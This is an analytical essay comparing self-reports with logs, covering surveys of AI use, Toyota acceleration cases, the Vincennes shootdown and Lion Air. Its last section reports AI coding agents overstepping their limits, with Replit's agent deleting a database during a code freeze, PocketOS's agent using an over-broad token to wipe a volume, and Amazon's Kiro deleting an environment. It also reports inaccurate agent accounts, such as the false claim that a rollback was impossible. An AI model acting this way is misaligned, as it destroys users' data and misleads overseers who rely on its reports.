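This correlation is a useful baseline for AI tools, although most of the studies were about phones and the correlation for AI use could be higher or lower. A person's estimate of her AI use may disagree with the log for reasons that aren't specific to AI. People both overestimate and underestimate their use, so there is no standard correction, such as cutting every estimate by a third.

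Parry and colleagues explain that media use is hard to recall because people fit it into many short moments and do other things at the same time. A programmer who checks on three agents between meetings uses AI in much the same way. Her estimate of her hours with them may be closer in quality to an estimate of phone use than to the task times in METR's first trial.

Logs have faults too, and some accident investigations have found that a person's account was right where the record was wrong. But logs are usually the better source for simple counts, such as how often someone opened a program.

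### Typing, deleting and switching

Logs can also show changes in working habits that people might not think to mention. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in records from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. The records covered October 2022 to October 2024 and contained about 152 million events, such as keystrokes and window changes, from 800 developers. Half of the developers had used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 onwards, and the other half had never used it.

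The researchers also asked 62 developers how their work had changed since they started using AI tools. The table shows the monthly trends in the logs beside the survey answers on related subjects.

| What the logs counted | Trend per month, AI users | Trend per month, non-users | What survey respondents said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | Productivity: 82.3% said it rose |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | Editing their own code: 43.5% more, 6.5% less, 50% no change |
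| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | Using code from elsewhere: 37.1% more, 19.4% less, 43.5% no change |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | Switching context: 25.8% more, 21% less, 53.2% no change |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | Code quality: 48.4% better, 9.7% worse |

The average AI user's monthly typing grew by 587 characters each month, so after two years they were typing about 14,000 more characters a month than at the start. The average non-user was typing about 1,800 more. AI users' monthly deletions rose by about 2,400 over the same period, so part of the extra typing was evidently deleted.

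Sergeyuk and colleagues surveyed 62 developers and analysed logs from 800 others, so they could not compare anyone's answers with that person's own record. Their data therefore cannot establish their conclusion that AI changes developers' work in ways that developers often don't notice. A respondent who reported no change in how often she switched context may have been right. The two groups also used different tools, since only 23 of the 62 named JetBrains's assistant among those they used most, while 42 named ChatGPT.

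The survey answers also agree with the logs more than the conclusion suggests. More respondents noticed an increase than a decrease in editing, use of outside code and switching, and the logs of AI users show an increase in all three. For switching, both the margin in the survey and the increase in the logs were small.

Some of the remaining difference comes from what each method measured. The logs recorded how often a developer returned to the editor from another window, whereas the survey asked about switching between tasks or trains of thought. A developer who leaves the editor to ask a chatbot about the bug she is fixing changes windows without switching tasks. One architect told the researchers that AI had ended the small interruptions of web searches. That could be true even if the architect's log showed more window changes than before.

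Typing is an even weaker measure of productivity, as Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who has to rewrite a poor suggestion three times will type more while getting less done. The people who took up AI may also have already been busier programmers, so we can't tell from the logs how much of the extra typing and deleting AI caused.

The study suggests that a developer not reporting a change in a habit is weak evidence that the habit stayed the same. Few people would notice that they were switching windows six more times a month. A manager who wants to know whether programmers delete more code since they began using AI can check the logs, and the programmers can explain why.

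### Helping with the work or doing it

Claims about who did which part are harder to compare with logs, because somebody has to decide what counts as the person's part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts uses of AI into augmentation, where the person and the AI work on a task together, and automation, where the AI does the task with little input from the person.

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Sixty-five percent of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, and 35% described it as automation. In Anthropic's usage data, 47% of tasks involved augmentation, 49% involved automation, and the rest were unclassified. People seemed to describe themselves as more involved in the work than the logs showed.

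Anthropic offered several explanations. The people interviewed may have differed from the people in the usage data, or may have used other companies' AI for some tasks. They may have reworked Claude's output after the conversation ended, which would not appear in the logs. Their descriptions may also have been inaccurate, perhaps because the work felt more collaborative than it was.

The interview percentage is also a share of people, while the usage percentage is a share of tasks. If a hundred people each used AI for ten tasks, six of them collaborative, they could all truthfully say that they mainly work together with AI. The interviews would then show 100% augmentation and the logs 60%. So the 18-point gap could arise even if everyone answered truthfully.

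An operator's log doesn't show the work a user does after the chat. If an analyst asks for a summary, copies it out and spends an hour rewriting it, the conversation looks like automation even though much of the final text is hers. A colleague would need her drafts as well as the log to check her account of how much the AI wrote.

All 125 creative professionals in the sample said they wanted to stay in control of what they made, but some gave themselves less credit when they described particular work. One artist described the ideas as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician reluctantly admitted that the software had most of the control. A general statement about how someone works may describe an ambition, so asking about a single piece is likely to get a more useful answer.

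*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) also compared self-reports with records, using a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and 200,000 transcripts of employees' work with Claude Code, its coding agent. Employees reported using Claude for roughly the same kinds of task as appeared in the transcripts, with debugging, understanding code and building new features prominent in both. People may find it easier to say what they use a tool for than how much difference it makes.

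The same employees estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive. Anthropic considered this roughly consistent with a 67% rise in the code changes each engineer completed per day after it adopted Claude Code. Becker and colleagues had warned against this kind of measure because developers who use AI may split the same work into more pieces. Anthropic also noted that the survey may have inflated employees' answers because it was not anonymous and asked them about their own company's product.

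### A survey linked to usage

The best way to test operators' accounts against logs is to compare each person's answers with their own logs. Anthropic came close to doing this in 2026. It launched a survey of Claude users in April and linked their answers to their usage from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

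Survey respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic grouped the answers by occupation and compared them with the share of each occupation's tasks that it had already seen people do with Claude. In occupations where people used Claude for a larger share of tasks, respondents also said that AI could do more. Their estimates were consistently higher than the usage figures.

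Respondents were saying what AI could do, while the usage data showed what people had already used Claude for, so the difference does not mean that respondents exaggerated. Anthropic adds that few people do every task in their occupation and that its survey mostly reached frequent users. The comparison was also between occupations, so it cannot show whether any one accountant was right about her own job.

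Anthropic did use individual records for a different purpose, to check whether the share of a person's sessions that were automated was related to their opinions. People with a higher share of automated sessions expected AI to do more of their work in future, were more hopeful about their pay and job prospects, and were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable.

None of this tested whether people described their own use correctly. Large majorities said that AI had improved the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work, but those answers were not compared with measured output. Reports of learning were not checked either. People who delegated heavily were about as likely as others to say they learned more with AI, but Anthropic cautions that they could still be losing skills.

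Anthropic could easily add a direct test by asking each person how often she hands a task to Claude without taking part in it, then comparing her answer with her sessions. The result would still cover only her work with Claude over a few weeks, but it would avoid the main weakness of both the JetBrains study and the interviews, which compared what one group said with what another group did.

### Use that people hide

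Besides making honest mistakes, people can misreport AI use because they worry about what others will think, which researchers call social desirability bias. Surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by as much as 40 percentage points. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) tested whether this bias could partly explain the disagreement in *Underreporting of AI use*.

In one survey, 338 university students answered questions about their own AI use and their fellow students' use. Asking about peers is called indirect questioning, and it is based on the idea that people will say things about others that they would not admit about themselves. The students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves, a gap of about 30 points.

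If students had reported their own use truthfully and judged their peers' use correctly, the two figures should have been about the same. KQED, a public broadcaster, pointed out that students may have understated their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both. A student who sees chatbots open on a few screens in the library may conclude that everyone uses them. Without logs for the same students, researchers cannot treat the 30-point gap as an estimate of how much use they hid.

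There is good reason to suspect that students hid some of their AI use. Kale told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that students fear their peers will think them dishonest or unable to do the work. Some may also worry that an honest answer would mean admitting they broke a rule. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* notes that some teachers allow AI if students cite it, while others ban it.

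Indirect questions do not guarantee honest answers either. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on this bias, warns that the usual remedies sometimes confuse people or make a subject seem more sensitive.

Workers describe similar pressures. In Anthropic's interviews with the general workforce, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker kept quiet after hearing a colleague say they hated AI, and told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process." A salesperson had heard colleagues say they thought slightly less of people who sent them AI-written emails, because it seemed lazy. Among the creative professionals interviewed, 70% mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of their AI use. These remarks show that people expect a penalty for using AI, and occasionally that a colleague has voiced disapproval, but they don't show how often people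 are penalized or how severe the penalty is.

People who leave out the tool's part may be hiding it, or they may have forgotten what came from the tool. Old drafts and chat histories may help someone who has forgotten, but someone who fears a penalty needs a reason to believe that an honest answer is safe.

The host of the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested that workers might instead exaggerate their AI use where employers want them to use it, and Imas agreed that the context matters. The analyst might tell the manager who bought the agent that it did nearly everything, but tell a client who pays for her judgment that it only helped with the formatting. The company's log could show how much she used the agent, but it would miss any work she did with a chatbot on her own phone.

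## Accident testimony compared with recorders

After a serious accident, investigators often have both a survivor's account and a machine's record of the same few seconds. They can also examine the wreckage, test the equipment and read the manuals. Few employers would check a programmer's claim about time saved as thoroughly.

This evidence is limited because accidents are unusual cases. Investigators download recorders and ask drivers which pedal they pressed only after something has gone wrong. Accidents can therefore show how an honest account goes wrong, but the share of mistaken accounts among them is not a reliable estimate of the share in ordinary work.

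### The Toyotas that sped up

In August 2009, a Lexus, made by Toyota, ran out of control near San Diego after a floor mat designed for another model trapped the accelerator. Four people died. The crash, Toyota's recalls and hearings in Congress prompted many more owners to complain that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Between March and August 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, inspected 58 Toyota and Lexus cars that had reportedly done so.

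Investigators mainly wanted the data from each car's event data recorder, or "black box". The recorder saves readings about once a second for the five seconds before a crash, including the car's speed, the position of the accelerator pedal, and whether the brake light switch is on.

A table in NHTSA (2011) includes the likely intention of each car's driver. The agency judged that the driver had meant to brake in 48 of the 58 cases. It based 39 of those judgments on the driver's own assertion and the other nine on the circumstances.

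| How the agency classed the incident | Cases | Driver taken to have meant to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal misapplication | 39 | 37 |
| Not unintended acceleration | 12 | 5 |
| No relevant recorder data | 6 | 6 |
| Trapped accelerator pedal | 1 | 0 |

"Pedal misapplication" means pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, or pressing both. The 39 drivers in the first row and the 39 who said they were braking are different but overlapping groups. At least 28 drivers are in both, because only 11 of the drivers who meant to brake fall outside the first row.

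The recorder data seldom supported the drivers' accounts. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* reports that 29 of the 39 recordings in the first row showed no braking. In another six, the brake came on only in the last second or at impact. The accelerator readings showed steady or increasing pressure in 35 cases, and NHTSA's table lists a brief spike in the other four.

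Most of these incidents began at low speed, 28 of them at 15 miles per hour or less and nearly always in a confined space such as a driveway or car park. Twenty-four of the 39 drivers were 65 or older.

The row for Case 3 describes a 2007 Toyota RAV4 with a driver aged 55 to 64. The entry for intention is "Apply Brakes", and the agency noted that the driver was slowing down in local traffic. Five seconds before the crash, the car was doing 26 miles per hour. The brake column reads "None" and the accelerator column "Sustained Application". The car crossed an intersection and hit a wall, but nobody was hurt.

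The driver complained that the car "sped out of control" and would not stop even though both pedals were down. The recorder data matched the driver's account of the accelerator but not of the brake. The agency concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

### How a sincere driver gets the pedal wrong

A driver who pressed the accelerator may sincerely say "I was braking." Schmidt (1989), in *Unintended Acceleration*, explained how this can happen by separating the choice of an action from the movement that carries it out. A driver pulling into a parking space correctly decides to brake, but her foot goes slightly off course and lands on the accelerator. Because her decision was right, nothing prompts her to check the movement, and drivers rarely look at their feet.

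When the car speeds up, the driver presses the pedal harder, as anyone would if the brakes seemed weak, and the car goes even faster. A few seconds later it hits something, and by then she may have lifted her foot or moved it to the brake.

A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake accurately remembers deciding to brake, pushing a pedal as hard as she could, and feeling the car accelerate. But she was never aware of which pedal she pushed, so she assumes it was the brake because that was what she intended, as Ericsson and Simon's model predicts.

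NHTSA encountered the same problem long before cars had electronic throttles. In 1986 it concluded from an eight-year investigation of General Motors cars that many drivers "continue to believe" they had been pushing on the brake (quoted in NHTSA, 2015).

A driver who is wrong about the pedal can still be right that the car behaved oddly. In the 1980s, owners of the Audi 5000 complained of sudden acceleration about 20 times as often as owners of the average car. Government investigators blamed pedal errors, but according to the National Academies, they also found that a faulty idle-speed control could make the engine surge. The surges were too weak to produce the acceleration that drivers described, but the investigators speculated that a surge might startle a driver into stamping on the wrong pedal. If so, the driver would be right about the surge even if wrong about having hit the brake,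 and an investigator who dismissed the whole account would miss a defect.

Toyota drivers' accounts also led investigators to a real fault. In 2007, the agency noticed five complaints that did not fit the usual pattern, because the cars were already travelling fast and kept accelerating for a long time. The drivers said the accelerator stayed down after they took their foot off it. Inspectors examined the cars and found loose rubber floor mats that could hold the pedal down, and Toyota recalled the mats.

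The one trapped pedal among the 58 inspections also shows a limit of the recorder, which measures the pedal's position but not what is holding it there. In case 15, a Lexus sped up as it approached a motorway exit at 57 miles per hour. The agency believed the driver had released the accelerator, but the recorder showed the pedal pressed throughout, along with sustained braking. Physical evidence confirmed that a floor mat had trapped the pedal. An investigator with only the accelerator reading could have blamed the driver.

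### Objections to the recorders

Critics argued that the agency had trusted the recorders too much. Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that Toyota stated in its own manual for the device that it was still validating the device's accuracy. Toyota also advised users to confirm the readings with other evidence.

Kane and colleagues also described a Toyota Tundra that crashed and killed its driver. The recorder's data put the change in speed on impact at 177 miles per hour, which was impossible. After Toyota found and corrected a software error, the same data gave 1.4 miles per hour, about what a car might experience when clipping a kerb, even though the Tundra was wrecked and its airbags had gone off. Toyota said the error affected only that model. According to Kane and colleagues, NHTSA read some of the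 58 recorders again with the new software and found no major changes.

Kane and colleagues had another reason to doubt the recorder in Case 3. It showed the accelerator down and the brake off, which should have made the car gain speed, but it also showed the car slowing at about the rate of moderate braking. They thought it more likely that the driver was braking against an open throttle and that the recorder had missed the braking. They said such contradictions "abound" among the 58 cases, but they worked through only this one and left a fuller analysis for a later report. They accepted that driver error probably explained some incidents.

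They also objected to the choice of cases, some of which were crashes without witnesses in which a family had only wondered whether the car was at fault. The agency classified 12 of the 58 cases as something other than unintended acceleration, so including those 12 did not inflate the count of pedal errors.

NHTSA answered similar points about recorders in 2015, when it turned down a petition from the owner of a 2010 Toyota Corolla. His wife had been parking behind another car when, she said, she pressed the brake lightly and the Corolla accelerated into it. The recorder seemed to support her:

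| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Brake | Accelerator signal (volts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 |
| 3.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 |
| 2.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.86 |
| 1.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | Off | 0.78 |
| 0 | 7.5 | On | 0.78 |

A signal of 0.78 volts means the pedal is at rest. The owner argued that the car had doubled its speed with the brake on and nobody touching the accelerator.

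The agency replied that the brake reading at zero came just after the impact, so it did not show that she had braked before the car sped up. The accelerator signal refreshed only about twice a second, and the recorder saved it only once a second, so a quick stab at the pedal could fall between two readings. The agency's engineers confirmed this in tests. They also drove the car more than 2,000 miles without reproducing the surge. Its brakes could stop it in under three feet from the speeds the owner described, and less than 20 pounds of pressure on the brake pedal could hold it still at full throttle.

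The brake tests are the strongest part of this reply because they do not depend on the recorder. A driver who pressed working brakes at walking pace would have stopped, whatever the engine was doing. For the drivers' accounts to be right, the brakes and throttle would have had to fail together and then recover without leaving physical evidence. The National Academies accepted the agency's reasoning on this point.

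The reply also confirms part of the critics' case, since it shows that a recorder can miss a brief press of a pedal, which might include a tap on the brake. But the drivers mostly described pressing hard while the car sped out of control, and a recorder is unlikely to miss that several times in a row. In 17 Corolla crashes that NHTSA examined for the petition, 12 recordings showed no braking and the other five showed only late braking.

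The evidence that most of these drivers pressed the wrong pedal is therefore strong for the group but weaker for any one driver. The agency's general arguments do not resolve the contradiction in case 3, where the car was slowing down. NASA engineers examined Toyota's electronics for the agency and found no evidence that they had caused such crashes, but wrote that this absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

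### Who was driving in Katy

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself.

ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) gives a fuller version from court documents. The driver said he last remembered travelling on Highway 6 with Full Self-Driving switched on, and then "passed out". Full Self-Driving is Tesla software that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it.

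The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, released preliminary findings on July 15. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, but adds that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone.

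The evidence therefore supports his statement that self-driving was on. Investigators also found that he had used it without trouble on several deliveries before the crash. A listener would naturally but wrongly conclude from his statement that the software had chosen the speed, because a driver can override the system's speed with the accelerator while self-driving is on.

He says he has no memory of the crash. If so, his claim about what was controlling the car in those seconds is an inference from what was controlling it when his memory stopped. That inference was reasonable, but it adds no evidence about those seconds.

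The car's data cannot show whether he passed out. According to ABC7 Chicago, medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. The court documents also say that he never touched the brake and that the car had no mechanical fault. In ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026), Tesla's head of artificial intelligence says that the accelerator stayed down even after the impact. An unconscious driver could have kept it down, but so could an alert one who thought he was braking or wanted to go faster.

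Investigators found he had searched the web for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches suggest he had been impatient with the software, which might have given him a reason to override it, but they do not show what he was doing in those last seconds.

Condon (2026) reported the override accurately in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, but the headline said that investigators had found a human steering the car, although the NTSB's preliminary report mentions only the accelerator.

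The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these findings, and it warned that they could change. Police had arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge on July 1. He had not entered a plea by July 16, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). NHTSA had also opened an investigation, and the victim's family was suing the driver and Tesla.

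### The aircraft that was climbing

The drivers in Texas and in the Toyota cases described their own actions. Sailors on the American cruiser USS Vincennes misreported what an aircraft was doing while they watched it on their screens.

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Sailors in the ship's combat information centre, where the captain and his officers directed the fighting, reported that the plane was descending towards them and speeding up. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

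Later that day, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior officer in the US armed forces, repeated the crew's account to reporters, saying that the aircraft had been losing altitude as it approached. But data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, showed the airliner climbing steadily.

A sailor also reported a radio identification code associated with F-14s, but the tapes showed that the airliner had sent only a code of the type civil aircraft use. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the sailor's equipment had probably still been set to the airport's location, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. He may well have seen the code he reported and attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

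The investigators wrote that once the crew believed an F-14 was coming, one sailor distorted the altitude information in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". They called this "scenario fulfillment" and also cited stress and sailors' fixation on their own tasks.

Later critics thought this put too much blame on the sailors' minds. The consoles showed altitude as a number on a small screen, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling. To tell, a sailor had to remember one reading and compare it with the next in the middle of a battle.

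Roberts and Dotterway (1995) pointed to another possible cause in *The Vincennes Incident*. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. When the computers matched both tracks to the same aircraft, they kept 4131. The system then gave 4474 to a distant American attack plane that was descending. A sailor who looked up 4474 would have seen a real fall in altitude and reported it correctly, but for the wrong aircraft.

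The tapes fit both explanations because they show what the airliner did, not which figure a sailor read. The difference matters for preventing a repetition. If the sailor misread the right number, better training or a clearer display might help. If he correctly read the number for another aircraft, the Navy needed to stop its computers from reusing track numbers so soon. The second explanation accounts for why he reported a descent without supposing that he saw one figure and called out another.

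Some critics considered both explanations too narrow. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, blamed the Vincennes's captain for acting aggressively. The captain had pursued the gunboats, which put his crew under the pressure that the Navy later cited to explain their mistakes.

### What the next crew did not know

On the evening of October 28, 2018, Lion Air flight 043 left Bali for Jakarta in a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers had just replaced one of the sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators later recovered the aircraft's flight data recorder, which held data from this flight and the next.

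As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, and it kept shaking for the rest of the flight. The shaking warns pilots that the wings may be about to lose lift. The crew also received warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose repeatedly began to drop.

The cause was MCAS, software that adjusts the tail to push the nose down when the angle of the wing seems too steep. It was responding to the false sensor reading. The pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Their gap in knowledge was more basic than the uncertainty about modes that researchers had found among other pilots, who knew which system they were trying to understand.

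The captain dealt with the problem without identifying it. He used two cutout switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the tail. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again. The crew adjusted the tail with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely in Jakarta.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, compared the crew's reports with the recorder in its final report on the accident (2019). The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude warnings had appeared, and that a light had indicated a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel. In an electronic report to the airline, he added that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction" and that he suspected the speed readings differed.

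He knew the speed trim system, which also moves the tail automatically. He correctly noticed which part of the aircraft was moving and that it was moving the wrong way. Naming speed trim was also close, because Boeing had developed MCAS as an extension of it. He was wrong about the source of the bad reading, which was the angle sensor. An engineer who knew about MCAS could have learned a good deal from his sentence, but it was not in the maintenance log.

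Neither report mentioned that the column had shaken throughout the flight or that the crew had used the cutout switches. Those omissions had little to do with MCAS being secret, because the pilots could feel the column shaking and the captain had moved the switches himself.

The engineers in Jakarta worked on the problems in the log. They flushed the lines that supply the airspeed and altitude instruments and cleaned an electrical connector in the system that adjusts how heavy the controls feel to the pilots. Their tests found nothing wrong, and they left the faulty angle sensor in place.

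The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. The log did not mention that on the previous flight the control column had shaken from takeoff to landing, or that the tail had kept pushing the nose down until the captain used the cutout switches. The KNKT listed the missing entries among nine factors that contributed to the crash. With a fuller log, the aircraft might have stayed on the ground, or the pilots might at least have remembered the switches, but nobody can know whether they would have survived.

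The captain of flight 610 countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before he handed control to his first officer. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

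## Users' accounts of chatbots and AI agents that went wrong

After an air crash, investigators read the flight recorder and publish what they find. When an AI agent fails, its log usually stays with the user or the company that sells the tool, so outsiders depend on what those two choose to disclose. The user can also ask the agent to explain what happened, and its answer often becomes part of the user's own account.

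### A deletion that could be undone

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. He posted about the project as he went. On the ninth day, his database of business contacts was empty.

PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces parts of the exchange that followed. The agent first wrote that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data." Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission. It said yes, and added that it had done so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. When he asked about a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, it said the deletion was irreversible.

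The rollback worked. In the post announcing this, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "Replit assured me" a rollback was impossible. The assurance came from the agent, but a reader could easily think that the company's staff had given it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own published instructions said a rollback also reversed changes to the database.

Lemkin saw the empty database, the agent's messages and the successful recovery himself, and his account of them is reliable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one the live app uses, so the agent's own statement is not the only evidence of the deletion. Masad also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which would explain its false statement about recovery without any intent to mislead.

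The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell what the agent was working on when it deleted the data. Fortune (2025) called the freeze a protective measure, but it was probably an instruction to the agent rather than a technical restriction, because Masad responded by promising a mode in which users could plan without risking their code. Fortune credited Lemkin with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credited Replit. Both may be right, if Lemkin used a recovery feature that Replit had built.

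Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the deletion and would have found that "it was wrong". He presumably meant the claim that the data was gone for good.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. Crane told the story the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

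The agent had found a token that let it send commands to Railway, and it used the token to delete the volume that stored the database.

| Subject | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | One command destroyed the volume in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation | Agreed; the website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but this older route did not |
| The token | Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data; Railway offered no way to limit a token | The token had the widest access available; narrower kinds existed, but the website did not make the choice obvious |
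| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old | Railway also kept copies elsewhere, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen |
| The data | Three months of reservations were gone | Railway recovered all of it |

Crane was right that the data had been deleted but wrong that it was lost. He had good reason to think so, because the screen showed no backups and, by his count, Railway had gone more than 30 hours without telling him whether it could recover anything. On Sunday he posted that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive restored it within 30 minutes of finding out.

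Both companies had an interest in how the incident was described. Crane's customers had lost their bookings on a Saturday morning and he had contacted lawyers, while Railway was promoting its service to people who use AI agents. They still agree on the command, the token's excessive power and the missing safeguard, which lends those details some credibility. Leib's report included no reply from Cursor or Anthropic, so it lacks the accounts of the companies that made the agent and the model.

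### What goes into a confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane presented this as proof: "This is the agent on the record, in writing."

An agent's explanation of its own actions is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent can often list its commands correctly because they are still in its context, the text it works from. But that text doesn't record how the model chose them, apart from any reasoning it wrote out at the time. A user who later asks why gets an explanation that fits the visible events, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons for choosing a stocking.

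The way a user asks also affects the answer. Lemkin's agent first said "something happened", then made a full admission after he accused it. The admission was true about the deletion, but a model inclined to agree might have admitted to a deletion that somebody else had carried out. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, asked to rate its own bad behaviour, gave itself 95 out of 100. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin also asked it for a grovelling apology letter. A model that expresses remorse after such requests is doing what it was asked. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that even with an identical prompt, a model can describe its own abilities differently each time.

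A confession can be wrong in the direction of guilt. The PocketOS agent said that it had violated every principle it was given, and quoted a rule against destructive "git" commands. Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code, and the command that deleted the volume had nothing to do with it. Read literally, the quoted rule did not cover what the agent did. An engineer who accepts the confession will conclude that the agent ignored a clear prohibition, when part of the trouble may have been that the prohibition was too narrow. (Crane says the project had explicit safety rules of its own, so another rule may have applied.)

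Agents' confessions then spread into other people's accounts. Crane wrote that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to "fix" a problem with a credential. The agent's reply has almost the same sentence, including the quotation marks around "fix". Railway also wrote in its article that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway could tell from its records that a command arrived and which token came with it, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. A reader who finds the same motive in the customer's account and the supplier's may think that one confirms the other, when both may come from a paragraph that the model generated after the event.

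The press also repeats agents' statements about their own failures. Fortune reported that Replit's agent "admitted" to panicking in response to empty queries, but the only source for this motive was the agent's own list of its failings. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists a headline about PocketOS in which the AI "cheerfully admits" its violations. The Verge was more careful, warning readers in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* that some of the details came from the chatbot.

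An agent's confession can still help an investigator who treats it as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes that it used a certain token, the investigator can look for that token in the log. Reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion is better evidence of its motive than a later explanation, because no accusation had influenced it yet, but it still isn't proof.

### User error or AI error at Amazon

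The only public accounts of the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, come from unnamed employees and the company. No agent-generated confession has surfaced.

The Financial Times published the employees' version in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter said a 13-hour interruption began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. They said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

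Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the interruption was brief and affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed an engineer's misconfigured access, "not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

The two sides disagree less about what happened than this exchange suggests. Amazon had told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepted that they were. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that such changes normally need a second person's approval, but this one did not. Amazon later made these reviews mandatory.

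The remaining dispute is mostly about which cause to name. The deletion required both that Kiro had permission to delete the environment and that it chose to do so as a repair. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but it does not follow that a person would have. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted the company's push for staff to use such tools.

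Amazon denied a second outage, calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. So there was a second event, though the newspaper may have named the wrong division.

Outsiders have not seen Amazon's internal review or Kiro's log, which might show more about what happened. The Financial Times does not say whether its sources read about Kiro's choice in a record, watched it happen or heard about it from a colleague.

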